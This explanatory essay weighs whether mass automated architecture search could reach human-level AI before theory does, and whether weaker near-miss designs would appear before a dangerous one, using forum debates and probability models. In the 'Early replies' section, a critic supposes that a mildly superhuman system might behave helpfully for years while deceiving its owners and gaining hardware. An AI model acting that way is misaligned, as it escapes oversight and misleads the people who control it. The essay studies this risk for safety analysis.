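# Reaching human-level AI by mass experiment: would many automated trials beat theory, and would many designs appear before a dangerous one?

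## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a machine that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. One argument about how developers might build it has two parts. The first is that a great many researchers and AI programs, trying varied designs, could get there before anyone works out a theory of intelligence. The second is that this search would produce many weaker or half-working designs before a clearly dangerous one, so people would have some warning. The two parts are easy to confuse, but each needs its own support.

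A software engineer set out the first part in 2023, in a series of comments on an internet forum about the risks of advanced AI. The comments were informal and included no data, but they described a specific procedure in enough detail that other forum users could criticize it point by point.

### What one trial involves

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, made of very large numbers of simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable numbers (parameters) that set how strongly one unit affects the next. A network's architecture is the set of computing parts it has and how they connect. It does not include size or training data, so two networks can share an architecture even if one is a thousand times larger than the other. Architectures with a common core mechanism form an architecture family. The best known is the transformer and its variants, the basis of most language models.

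A new network starts with random parameters and produces nonsense. In a training run, a computer feeds it examples, measures the error in its output and slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce that error, repeating the process for anywhere from minutes to months. The main resource this uses is compute, the amount of calculation, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Scaling means giving much the same design more compute, parameters and data.

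Developers measure how good the trained network is with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Because a full-size training run can cost millions of dollars, they also use proxy tests, in which they train a small version of a design and use its score to guess how the large version would do. In an architecture search, a program automates this cycle. It proposes a design, trains it, scores it and uses the score to choose what to try next. The program's search space is the set of designs it can propose, and it will never find a design outside that set, however long it runs.

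A research agent is a language model with tools that can plan an experiment, write the code, run it and read the results with little human help. It is more flexible than an ordinary architecture search, which picks from a given set of options, because it can at least in principle add new ones.

### The proposed search

The engineer's scheme depends on an enormous benchmark on which a high score would count as human-level AI. A computer must be able to grade every task, and people must be able to attempt the same tasks to provide a score for comparison. Even the top one percent of people should fall short of full marks, and the tasks should vary so much that no system could pass by memorising answers. Most of the credit would go to generality, and complicated single-purpose designs would lose points. For example, a system that had learned to handle fine wire with a robot arm, and had separately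 passed an electronics exam, would earn extra points for building a working circuit at the first attempt.

One critic pointed out that automatic grading leaves out much of what people value. The engineer answered by narrowing the target to a machine that could do industrial, construction, driving, logistics and software work. Such a machine could copy and improve itself, the engineer argued, so it did not matter whether it could also write a good novel. That is a defensible definition of human-level AI, but narrower than the usual one.

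The next step is to build a library of parts. The engineer argued that most AI papers reuse techniques from a finite stock, so programmers could rebuild each published technique as a module with standard connections. A short file could then specify a whole system by listing the modules and which ones feed into which. Another writer has conjectured that about five core types of network block and a few dozen classical algorithms would be enough for AGI. The search fails from the start if the stock is missing something essential, and neither conjecture shows whether it is.

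The file is a string of choices, so each candidate system can be written as a number, and any program that can output a number can propose one. The engineer did not expect blind guessing to work. Ten kinds of module and twenty slots give 10^20 possible designs, which would take about 270 billion years to test at a million trials a day. Results therefore have to guide the search. A program that learns from rewards would use the benchmark scores to learn which design features tend to go with success. Each round would keep several high-scoring designs that differed from one another, and these would propose the next round. If a proposal repeated an earlier one, the search would reuse the stored results instead of running the training again. One of the benchmark's tasks would be to design a better system for the benchmark, so better candidates would also be better searchers. People in the field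 call this loop recursive self-improvement.

The engineer wrote that, with a large compute budget, this search could try more techniques within a year or two than everyone in the field had tried since it began. The date of human-level AI would then depend on when somebody runs the search. If somebody runs it in 2030, AGI comes in 2032, but if nobody runs it until 2098, AGI comes in 2100. Aldred (2023), in *[Our World in Data] AI timelines* shared a chart by the researcher Max Roser that combines the forecasts of 1128 people: 812 AI experts, 315 forecasters from the prediction platform Metaculus, and Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a detailed study. The forecasts showed no consensus. If the engineer was right, much of that disagreement comes down to when somebody will pay for the search.

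The claim about numbers is weaker than it sounds. If every new combination of old modules counts as a technique, beating the field's historical total mostly reflects how techniques are counted. The total matters only if some combination is much better than what people already have and an affordable trial would reveal it.

Full-size trials are very expensive. The engineer guessed at a system of ten trillion parameters running on about $33 million worth of chips, with many such clusters working side by side. Another estimate from the same forum was far higher, with a single training run of 10^26 FLOP occupying 166,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $4.1 billion, for thirty days. A cluster of that size could run twelve such trials a year, or perhaps twice as many with less precise arithmetic. A search with millions of trials must therefore use proxy tests. The engineer accepted this, and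 also that scores on small networks would never perfectly match full-scale scores.

That mismatch may be the hardest part of the scheme. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, an essay on whether self-improving AI could lead to superintelligence, Goertzel says the main difficulty is getting a component that sort of works in a small test to work at scale. This takes more than tuning settings. Developers end up adjusting pieces of the algorithm, rethinking how the system represents knowledge and reworking how each component communicates with its neighbours. A good research agent might be able to make these changes, whereas a program that only selects modules from a library can't, so the argument is stronger with agents running the trials than it was in its original form.

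### Three routes to human-level AI

Mass experiment competes with two other routes. The first is to work out in theory what intelligence requires, then derive a design and build it. Nuclear weapons were developed more or less this way, since physicists could calculate that a chain reaction was possible before anyone had made a bomb. One participant in the forum discussions noted that no such equations exist for AGI. The steam engine supports the case for experiment, because it was in use long before there was a theory of it. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines from 1712, at an efficiency of around half a percent, and Sadi Carnot did not publish his theory of heat engines until 1824.

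The other rival is to scale one design that already works. This needs little theory beyond measured curves that relate a network's average error to its compute, parameters and data. In the best-known defence of this approach, the essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that use more compute beat methods that build in human knowledge. In Sequoia Capital's *The New Ideas Needed for AGI*, which accompanies an episode of the investment firm's podcast, Mike Knoop of the software company Zapier agrees with Sutton, except that he thinks architecture search itself had not yet benefited from scaling. As support, Sequoia Capital cites ARC-AGI, a benchmark of puzzles that tests reasoning on unfamiliar problems, where the most effective solutions at the time explored architectures automatically. This is one guest's opinion and one benchmark, but if Knoop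 is right, nobody had yet tried the broad search with serious resources.

The engineer's own view of scaling is awkward for the argument. The engineer wrote in one comment that scale was the only thing that had mattered so far, and that the leading companies had run at most about ten full-scale experiments between them. In the same comment, the engineer repeated, with apparent approval, the opinion that other kinds of network would probably have done as well as the transformer at that size. If so, searching over designs gains very little. The search is worthwhile only if some untried design is much better than the familiar ones, or has an ability that they lack at any size. Continual learning, where a system keeps acquiring skills after its training has ended, is a common candidate for such an ability. And as long as scaling keeps producing better systems, companies have little reason to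 move their best people to anything else.

In practice the routes overlap. Scott Garrabrant, who researches the mathematical theory of AI agents, is said to have remarked that a mind can be either built or found by search, that deep learning was heading towards search, and that this meant trouble. Ordinary software is mostly built, because programmers choose what each part does. Training a neural network is mostly search. The training procedure goes through possible parameter settings until the errors are small, and the people who run it often cannot explain the result. So even a company that scales a single architecture is searching over parameters. Mass experiment adds a search over designs, and the winning designs could succeed for reasons that nobody understands, whether those reasons lie in the design or in the trained parameters.

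### The speed claim and the order claim

The speed claim is that mass experiment reaches human-level AI sooner than theory does. The claim doesn't cover scaling, so mass experiment could easily beat theory and still get there later than a company that trains a larger transformer.

The order claim is that many less capable designs appear before one that is clearly dangerous. A system is clearly dangerous once tests or events have shown that it can do grave harm, though it may well be dangerous before anybody knows it. A near-miss is a system that falls just short of a stated level of capability or danger.

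One of the engineer's illustrations fits the order claim, although the engineer used it to make a different point. Suppose shops had sold fissile material by the gram in a world where nobody took the idea of a bomb seriously. Experimenters would first have built devices that multiply neutrons, then a self-sustaining pile, and only then a weapon. In a separate debate about how suddenly AI will advance, one forecaster gave a more general reason to expect this kind of order. The forecaster argued that useful ideas in past technology, including computer science, have not been so few and so large that one discovery changes everything. On this view, somebody would be very unlikely to stumble on a secret algorithm that brought an unprecedented jump in performance and had no inferior predecessors. This is a reasonable summary of past technology, but probability models are needed to show how far chance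 and the size of a search support the expected order.

The speed claim and the order claim can each be true without the other. If general intelligence needs five components, and four of them together do almost nothing, then scores would stay flat through thousands of trials until one trial combined all five. The search might still finish decades before any theory, making the speed claim true, but the order claim would be false because there would be almost no near-misses. If the search instead improves in tiny steps, it could produce near-misses for years, only for a small group to derive a working design on paper first. The order claim would then be true and the speed claim false. The order claim could even be true without a variety of designs, if a company kept scaling one architecture and each version was a little more capable than the last.

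The two claims are also in some tension. The engineer compared the search to an exponential process, in which all the progress comes right at the end. Suppose that capability, on some suitable scale, doubles ten times during a two-year search. A system with half the final capability then appears about ten weeks before the end, and one with a quarter appears about twenty weeks before the end. The weaker designs come first, as the order claim requires, but there is little time to study them.

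### Early replies

The engineer also believed that the search would stop at a tolerable level of intelligence. Once a system had full marks on every task, further improvement would earn no reward, just as an amplifier's output cannot rise above its supply voltage. Because people had written the tests, the result would be a "low superintelligence", smarter than people but not overwhelmingly so. Limited hardware and a shortage of robots would hold it back further. It also would not learn to manipulate anyone, because the benchmark contained no people to deceive and awarded no points for deception.

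A computer scientist on the forum disagreed with almost all of this. People invented chess and Go, yet machines play both far better than any person, so a test written by people need not limit a system to roughly human ability. Networks can also keep improving on new examples after their training error reaches zero. When researchers run out of useful tests, they write harder ones, and a system able to do a researcher's job could do the same. Deception could arise without being trained for, since language models are good at many things that nobody specifically trained them to do. The measured curves forecast average performance fairly well, but particular abilities can appear abruptly, and an ability to deceive might be one of them.

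The engineer conceded that the barriers were soft and that intelligence could wear them down, given time. The critic then asked what a mildly superhuman system might do with ten years. It could behave helpfully throughout, become popular and let its owners give it more and more hardware for ordinary commercial reasons. The critic argued only that a system could do this, not that it would want to. This is a possible problem for the order claim, because such a system would be dangerous for a decade without being clearly dangerous, and even many earlier near-misses would be little help to people who took it for another useful product.

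Other replies disputed the speed claim. One participant expected brute-force search to take even longer than the ordinary, unfocused progress of the field. The exchange ended close to a compromise, in which the first group to reach AGI would be the one with the highest product of compute and good ideas. Under that rule, extra compute can make up for weaker ideas up to a point, but a group with no good ideas would fail however much compute it had. The engineer had claimed less here than in the statement about a year or two, saying that automated search would let teams with plenty of chips and middling talent find AGI, but that they would not be first unless the most talented people were for some reason unavailable to them.

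Another critic questioned whether variations on known methods included any better designs. A simple evolutionary program with a set of tests can improve itself by tuning its own mutation rate, but it will never invent gradient training, the error-reducing procedure behind modern neural networks, because its search space contains nothing like it. The engineer replied that earlier architecture searches had outdone human designers on narrower problems, and that a large enough library would contain gradients and much else. The engineer expected the search to find something stronger than earlier designs but to miss the best possible one, because the samples would be finite, the proxies imperfect and the data noisy, the library would contain only what people or machines had already tried, and hardware suits some algorithms better than others.

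## What more trials can find: probability and evolution

In the simplest model of a search, each trial picks a design at random, the test measures its quality exactly, and the laboratory keeps the best one. How much the best result improves with more trials depends on how quality varies across the possible designs, and above all on how quickly designs become rarer at the highest levels of quality.

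### The best of many random draws

Suppose the quality of each trial's result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The results of n trials divide that range into n + 1 gaps with the same average length, so the best result is on average n/(n + 1). That average is 0.9 for nine trials and about 0.99 for a hundred. Going from a hundred trials to 10,000 adds less than 0.01, because the best result is already close to the maximum. If the maximum quality in the search space is below human level, no number of trials will reach human level.

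Quantities that are the sum of many small influences tend to follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. The chance that one draw lies more than x standard deviations above the mean then falls roughly as e^(−x²/2). The best of n draws tends to lie where that chance is about 1/n, which is roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, where ln is the natural logarithm. This formula gives slightly too high a value for realistic numbers of draws. On average, the best draw is actually 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for 100 draws, 3.9 for 10,000 and 4.9 for a million.

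In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme results are rare but can be very large. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, where the chance of exceeding x is x^(−β) and a smaller β means a heavier tail. The best of n draws grows as n^(1/β). With β = 2, running a hundred times as many trials produces a best design ten times as good. With β = 5, it is only about 2.5 times as good.

| How quality varies | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
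|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, from 0 to 1 | 0.990 | 0.9999 | 0.999999 |
| Normal, in standard deviations above average | 2.5 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Exponential, in multiples of the average | 5.2 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| Pareto with β = 2, in multiples of the minimum | 18 | 177 | 1,770 |

A laboratory that runs 100 times as many experiments therefore gains almost nothing in the uniform case and a great deal in the Pareto case. In the normal case, its best design improves by about one standard deviation. A design at least four standard deviations above average turns up about once in 32,000 draws, one at five about once in 3.5 million, and one at six about once in a billion. Nobody knows how far above average a design must be to reach human-level AI. The extra trials could determine whether the laboratory finds one if the threshold is five standard deviations, but they would hardly help if it is eight.

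The gain also depends on how quality is measured. Suppose that quality means how little compute a design needs for a given result, and that each standard deviation of improvement halves that amount. The best design from 10,000 trials would then be about 2.5 times as efficient as the best from 100. That is a modest gain for a hundredfold increase in experiments, but it applies to every training run the laboratory does afterwards, so trials that use little compute could still save more than they use.

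The economist Jones (2022) proves in *Recipes and Economic Growth* that after n draws from any continuous distribution, the chance that the next one beats the record is about 1/n. A laboratory therefore has to double its total number of trials to get an even chance of a new record. A hundredfold increase brings between four and five new records on average. The shape of the distribution affects only the size of each improvement.

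### Research as a lottery

Economists have used this model to study technology in general. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997) describes researchers drawing new production techniques from probability distributions, with each breakthrough making the next one harder to find. Kortum wanted to explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States stayed roughly constant over four decades while the number of people employed in research rose sixfold. In the model, steady productivity growth requires an exponentially growing number of draws from a distribution with a Pareto tail. With a thinner tail, such as the exponential, the same growing effort adds a fixed amount each year, so percentage growth falls toward zero.

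Combining parts from the engineer's library could get round this, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. If a design can include or leave out each of N parts, there are 2^N designs, so each new part doubles the total. Jones shows that this growth is fast enough to make up for thin tails. The best of K draws from an exponential distribution grows with the logarithm of K, so the best of 2^N designs improves in proportion to N. If N grows by a constant percentage each year, the quality of the best design does too.

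But the researchers in this model learn the quality of every combination of the ingredients they have processed. A library of 60 modules has about 10^18 combinations, and a laboratory learns only about the ones it trains. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) had already compared research to an agricultural station that cross-breeds plant varieties, and argued that the ability to process potential ideas into usable form limits growth more than the supply of ideas does. Jones also repeats a story about the economist George Akerlof, who supposedly agreed that the number of combinations was huge but asked whether most of them weren't like chicken ice cream.

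In mass experiment, K is the number of trials the budget pays for. Whether that is enough depends on how thick the tail is, and the evidence on this is indirect. Kortum's version, which has thick tails, predicts a constant flow of valuable new ideas even as the number of researchers grows, because each idea is large. Thin tails require a rising flow of small ideas. Jones finds that yearly patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have all risen substantially, which favours thin tails and so a modest return on extra trials. But patent counts are weak evidence about neural networks, because they also reflect law and habit and cover the whole economy.

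The patent record gives some support to the idea of a library. Jones cites work by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas which found that the share of US patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from half in the 1800s to more than three quarters in recent decades. Recombination is clearly a normal way to invent things, but that doesn't mean the parts for human-level AI are already in the library.

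### Searching with guidance

Drawing designs at random is one of the least efficient ways to search. A design with a thousand choices and ten settings for each has 10^1000 possible versions. If every atom in the observable universe had tested a trillion versions a second since the Big Bang, together they would have tested fewer than 10^110.

Now suppose that each choice adds its own amount to the score regardless of the others. The laboratory can start from any design, change one setting at a time and note the effect. After about 9,000 trials, it can combine the best setting for every choice to get the best of all 10^1000 designs. If the effects of the settings follow a bell curve, this design is about 50 standard deviations above average, compared with 3.9 for the best of the same number of random draws.

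Real choices interact, so no search does this well. At the other extreme is a combination lock, which gives no sign when nine digits out of ten are right, so there is no partial progress to guide a search. Most problems lie somewhere between these extremes, and how well a search works depends on where. Gyges makes this point in *Counting Arguments and AI* against the argument that a space is too large for anyone to find anything in it. Selection keeps each small gain and builds on it, and things that work tend to resemble other things that work. The proteins that let the eye detect red and green are about 96 percent alike, so evolution could reach one from the other without starting again. On this view, the size of the space hardly matters as long as a path of small improvements runs through it, but the path ends where any further improvement would require a large jump.

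Theory helps by removing choices. If it settles 990 of the thousand, 10^10 designs remain, and a large search could cover those with tests that need little compute. In a search that tries everything, settling just two ten-way choices helps as much as running 100 times as many experiments. Even a partial theory of intelligence can do this. For example, knowing that nearby parts of an image usually belong together rules out a vast number of ways to connect a network. This supports the forum exchange's compromise that compute and good ideas multiply each other. Theory can also show which choices are independent, and so which experiments a laboratory can run separately.

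### How noise flatters the winner

So far we have assumed that every test measures quality exactly. A proxy test measures true quality plus an error, so picking the highest score favours designs whose errors happened to raise their scores.

Suppose that true quality and error both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4, so the best of 100 scores is on average 2.5 × 1.4, or 3.5. Half of the variation in scores is error, so on average half of the winner's lead is luck and its true quality is about 1.8. The gap between the winner's score and its true quality grows quickly as the error increases.

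| Size of the error compared with the real differences | Trials | Winner's apparent quality | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Equal | 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Equal | 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Twice as large | 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| Twice as large | 10,000 | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| Twice as large | 1,000,000 | 10.9 | 2.2 |

A million trials on the worst of these tests yield a poorer design than a hundred exact trials. The winner's score still keeps rising with more trials, so researchers who looked only at their own scores would think the search was going very well.

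A laboratory can reduce this problem by testing the finalists again. If test error is as large as the real differences between designs, it could run 10,000 rough trials, retest the top 100 exactly and keep the best one. The chosen design's true quality would average about 3.8, almost as good as if all 10,000 tests had been exact. This strongly favours the engineer's scheme, which keeps several high scorers from each round. But the second test has to be better than the first. Repeating a small training run averages out luck in the starting parameters or the order of the data. It can't reveal that a design works well when small and badly when large, which is the problem Goertzel described, because the same error appears in every repeat. Only larger runs can reveal that, and testing even a hundred finalists at full scale would strain the richest laboratory's compute.

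### Evolution as an existence proof

Natural selection is a guided search with no theory behind it, and it produced human beings. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec have both argued from this that engineers can probably produce human-level AI too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish two versions of the argument. The first is that the problem can't be extremely hard, since a blind process solved it, however engineers end up solving it. The second, which is much closer to mass experiment, is that engineers will be able to run an artificial evolution on fast enough computers and get similar results.

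Both versions assume that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve, but people would find themselves on a planet where it had evolved however hard that was. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces human-level intelligence. Any observers would still find that it had evolved on their own planet. This is an observation selection effect, because the evidence comes only from planets where observers evolved.

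Whether human existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily depends on an unsettled question about probability. The self-indication assumption holds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers like them exist. If intelligence evolves easily, far more planets have observers, so this assumption favours easy evolution by a factor of up to 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom note that some will object to drawing such a strong empirical conclusion from almost no evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers in some reference class, such as evolved intelligent beings. All such beings come from planets where intelligence evolved, so human existence is no evidence of how hard that was, and other evidence has to settle the question.

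Intelligence has also evolved outside the human line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses have since developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also became intelligent along separate lines. Humans could have existed without any of this happening, so the step from simple nervous systems to fairly complex minds was probably not a fluke. But the evolution of the shared ancestor might have taken great luck, perhaps because neurons are unlikely to evolve. Octopus brains may also work in a way that could never scale up to human level.

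Timing is a second clue. Suppose evolution had to pass several hard steps in order, each normally taking longer than the Earth stays habitable. On the rare planets that pass them all in time, the steps are spaced roughly evenly, and the time left over is about as long as one gap between steps. The Earth has perhaps a billion habitable years left, which is evidence against a large number of steps. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that with seven steps, only 21 percent of successful planets would have finished as early as the Earth did. The same model implies that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

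This is moderately good news for a search that starts with working neural networks, since many of the possible barriers come before that point. There could still be a barrier between the octopus and the human, because we know of no second species that evolved human-level intelligence.

### The price of repeating it

Even if evolution was easy in this sense, simulating it would take an enormous amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that the world's insects have about 10^24 neurons, and multiplied by ten to 10^25 to allow for all other animals. To simulate a billion years of their activity in one year, a computer would have to sustain between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP per second, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron had to be. The fastest machine of the time reached 10^16, and a century of progress at the usual rate would not have closed the gap. A deliberate search could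 avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether that would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a study of when transformative AI might become affordable, made a simpler estimate of the computation evolution used. Nervous systems have existed for about 10^16 seconds. The average ancestor was probably something like a nematode worm, performing about 10^4 FLOP per second, with 10^21 such creatures alive at any time. Multiplying these numbers gives 10^41 FLOP. The giant training run in the previous section's example used 10^26 FLOP, so repeating evolution would take 10^15 such runs. At twelve runs a year, the $4.1 billion cluster would take about 80 trillion years.

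Critics have proposed both higher and lower figures. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that the estimate counts neurons but leaves out the world the animals lived in, which a simulation would have to supply. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected the proposed corrections, including a molecule-by-molecule simulation of the Earth, which would raise the total to 10^60, and selection effects, which could raise the original figure by up to six orders of magnitude. Their own upper bound was about 2 × 10^40, slightly below Cotra's. They calculated it by converting the energy the Earth has received from the Sun into computation at the efficiency of a human body. The highest figures seem a poor guide to engineering. Shulman and Bostrom had already argued that an artificial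 environment built to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature.

Cotra treated 10^41 FLOP as a high figure and gave only about a 10 percent chance that developers using the methods of 2020 would need more. One reason was AlphaStar, a program that learned to play the video game StarCraft at a professional level. Its training used about 10^23 FLOP, less than the world's nervous systems used in one second of evolutionary history. If engineers needed as much computation as evolution did to produce a given level of ability, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as a primitive jellyfish. Later events also suggest that engineers need less. A 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, credits Cotra with foreseeing the AI boom but finds that the report's central forecast, a date in the 2050s, now looks too late to be plausible.

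Cotra's figures also suggest how much computation a good design could save. A human brain performs perhaps 10^15 FLOP per second, or about 10^24 FLOP in its first 32 years. Evolution took 10^17 times as much, most of it to find the design. Somebody who already had the brain's learning method could in principle skip nearly all of that computation. Cotra doubted that developers could train a system with as little computation as a brain uses, since current methods need far more data than a child does. But the gap is so large that theory, or borrowing from the brain, could still save an enormous amount.

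### Would people write the algorithm instead?

Byrnes (2021) starts from that gap and raises a different objection in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, arguing that developers won't leave the main design work to an automated search. Byrnes distinguishes an outer algorithm, which searches, from the inner algorithm it finds. In the evolutionary picture, the outer algorithm discovers a whole learning method from scratch, and the developers have no idea how the result works. Byrnes instead expects people to write the learning algorithm themselves and let it acquire knowledge by training, much as a genome specifies a brain that then learns over a lifetime.

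The main reason is the computation each trial needs. Automated design suits algorithms that take little computation to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as a program that recognises trucks in photographs. It suits learning algorithms less well, because they rest on fairly simple principles and can occupy a supercomputer for weeks. An early human-level learner might need weeks, months or over a year to show whether it worked, so an outer search over designs would get only "dozens of bits" of information to guide it.

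Picking the best of 1,000 candidates gives about ten bits of information, and specifying one design out of 10^1000 takes about 3,300 bits. If each round reveals only which candidate won, the search needs more than 300 rounds, or over 27 years at a month per round. With a million candidates in each round it would still need about 14 years, so a thousand times as many machines would only halve the time. Researchers learn more from a full set of scores than from the winner alone, which is why the one-at-a-time search did so well. Still, this rough calculation shows that running trials faster or learning more from each helps much more than running more of them at once.

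Byrnes adds that a method found by blind search would run slowly. If the inner algorithm needed to sort a list and nobody had supplied a sorting routine, the search might build one out of matrix multiplications, which would take many times as much computation as ordinary code. Historical examples also support human design. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds rather than evolving aircraft over many generations, and people had invented all the well-known learning algorithms themselves.

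One critic replied that machine learning is unlike aviation because it already depends on massive automated search. Training had produced huge changes in what networks could do with little change to the outer algorithm. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, could read an article and answer questions about it, so in a sense training had already found a learner. The critic also doubted that much speed would be lost if researchers chose an architecture that suited their chips. Byrnes conceded that arguments from history have limits, but did not think GPT-3's kind of learning would be enough for AGI without further training along the way. On speed, Byrnes answered that an older type of network would be hopeless at reinventing something like tree search, in which a program explores many possible sequences of moves, and that people would get round this by inventing better architectures.

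The objection is weaker against the engineer's scheme than it first appears. Byrnes exempts architecture search, where a program adjusts choices within a method that people wrote, and finds it entirely plausible that such searches will contribute to AGI. Searching a library of published techniques is much closer to architecture search than to evolution. Research agents don't fit neatly into either category. An agent can read the record of a failed run, form a hypothesis about what went wrong and write a new learning rule in ordinary code, which is the engineering work Byrnes expected people to do. The agent learns far more from each trial this way than it would from a single score, but it still has to wait for the training run to finish.

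## Would near-misses come first?

Around the start of 2020, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah and a forum user named Ofer argued about whether a very large architecture search could produce human-level AI without warning. They were commenting on an issue of the *Alignment Newsletter*, Shah's digest of AI safety research, which explained why Shah and three other researchers were fairly optimistic. Shah expected problems to show up in weaker systems first and researchers to then fix them, since nobody wants to build an AI that works against its owners. On that basis, Shah saw a roughly 90 percent chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe, even without extra work by specialists in such risks. If capability jumped suddenly instead, Shah put the chance of doom at 70 percent, but was very unsure what such a world would look like. Most of Shah's optimism therefore depended on problems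 appearing in weaker systems first.

### A billion-dollar search

In Ofer's scenario, a leading laboratory spends $1 billion on one architecture search, using a search space slightly different from earlier ones. The search finds a complicated design that turns out to be AGI after the laboratory trains it with a huge amount of compute. This can happen without anyone understanding the principles of intelligence, and no model before this search has come close to AGI.

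Shah replied that such a jump requires a fragile design, one that stops working if changed even slightly. Most guided searches are local, meaning they make small changes to existing designs and keep whatever scores better. A fragile design is like the earlier combination lock, so a local search can't find it unless it happens to start there. A design that isn't fragile has many slightly worse versions around it, and Shah expected a search to find one of those first.

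Shah imagined a design with a thousand choices and ten settings for each, where exactly one combination is best, and expected near-misses to be several orders of magnitude more common than the best design. Simple counting supports this, since 9,000 designs differ from the best one in a single setting and about 40 million differ in two. If one or two wrong settings reduce performance only slightly, a search will almost certainly find one of these designs before the best one. But if every change either makes no difference or ruins the design, there are no near-misses.

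Shah also asked why anyone would go from a $1 million search to a $1 billion search without trying a $10 million search first. Ten times the money buys up to ten times as many designs, or designs up to ten times as large. If the search picks designs at random, testing ten times as many makes success at most ten times as likely. A near-miss needs slightly less of whatever AGI requires, so Shah expected a $100 million search to have found the near-misses already.

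That warning is more reliable the more common near-misses are. Suppose $1 billion buys enough random trials to find one AGI design on average. If near-misses are ten times as common as AGI designs, the $100 million search finds one near-miss on average and has a 37 percent chance of finding none. If they are a thousand times as common, the $100 million search finds about a hundred on average, and even a $10 million search finds about ten. For the warning to be reliable, near-misses therefore have to outnumber AGI designs by much more than the factor by which the budget grows from one search to the next.

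Ofer agreed that smaller searches would come first, but doubted that they would necessarily end in near-misses. A local search sometimes gets lucky and finds a far better design than most runs do, even from an ordinary starting point. Two searches of the same space can also follow very different paths from different random starting points, and this is more likely if the space is slightly different. Finally, the near-misses could all occur within the successful run. Capability would rise gradually during the search, but people outside the laboratory would see nothing close to AGI before it finished.

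Shah thought that the appeal to luck and new paths reintroduced fragility in another form, since it doesn't explain why this search took the one good path when all the others had missed it. That reply is fair if good paths are rare, but it doesn't rule out near-misses within a single run, which require no luck. The staff of a $1 billion search would surely look at its scores as they came in, but they might have only days to decide what the scores meant.

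Ofer also pointed out that a guided search ends at a near-miss only if it can't get from there to AGI. Even if there are many near-misses, few runs will stop at one if most lead straight on to something better. Shah accepted this but replied that the $100 million search would still have reached the near-misses. That is plausible if a cheaper search makes the same improvements in the same order but runs out of money before reaching AGI.

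Shah noted that spending more on architecture search had brought relatively small improvements, and saw no reason to expect anything different from the next three or four orders of magnitude of compute. Ofer replied that extrapolating deep learning's pre-2011 trends would have missed the revolution that followed. Shah suspected that forecasts based on compute would have done well and only those based on time would have failed, because what changed in 2012 was how much compute researchers used.

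Part of the disagreement was about what counts as a surprise. Ofer took Shah to mean that researchers about to build AGI would probably see more than a very small chance of it arriving within the next 30 days. Shah agreed, but was asking whether the world economy would double in one year before it had completed a doubling over four years. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, roughly six times the recent rate, which everyone would notice. A laboratory's staff could easily have a month's warning while the public had none.

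### How long the warning lasts

Ofer and Shah used shares of 10^−10 for AGI designs and 10^−9 for near-misses as an illustration, although Shah thought the real shares would be far smaller. The same numbers can illustrate how the claim that near-misses come first depends on the speed of the search. Suppose that each trial independently has a 10^−9 chance of producing a near-miss and a 10^−10 chance of producing a dangerous design, and that no design is both.

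Nearly all trials produce neither a near-miss nor a dangerous design, and these don't affect which comes first. Among the rest, near-misses outnumber dangerous designs ten to one, so the chance that a near-miss comes first is about 91 percent. On average, ten near-misses appear before the first dangerous design, but there is a 9 percent chance that none do and a 25 percent chance that two or fewer do, so near-misses are a less dependable warning than the average alone would make them seem.

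At a billion trials a month, the first dangerous design takes ten months to appear on average, and at a hundred times that rate it takes about three days.

| Trials a month | Average wait for a near-miss | Average wait for a dangerous design | Chance that a near-miss comes at least a month before any dangerous design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 month | 10 months | 82% |
| 10 billion | 3 days | 1 month | 33% |
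| 100 billion | 7 hours | 3 days | 0.004% |

The chance that a near-miss comes first is 91 percent in every row, so a faster search shortens only the time to react. At the highest speed, dangerous designs would have to be a hundred times rarer to restore the ten months. A laboratory could also program the search to halt at the first near-miss, which would give it a 91 percent chance of stopping before a dangerous design appears, at any speed. This works only if the tests can recognise a near-miss and the laboratory is willing to stop.

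If dangerous designs are as common as near-misses, the chance that a near-miss comes first is 50 percent, and on average one near-miss appears before the first dangerous design. If near-misses are a thousand times as common, the chance is 99.9 percent. Nobody has measured this ratio for real designs, and it depends heavily on how people distinguish a near-miss from an ordinary failure.

### When trials are related

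Real trials affect one another. In the engineer's scheme, every design draws on the same library, and each round starts from the winners of the last. These links can change the result in several ways, even if the overall shares stay ten to one.

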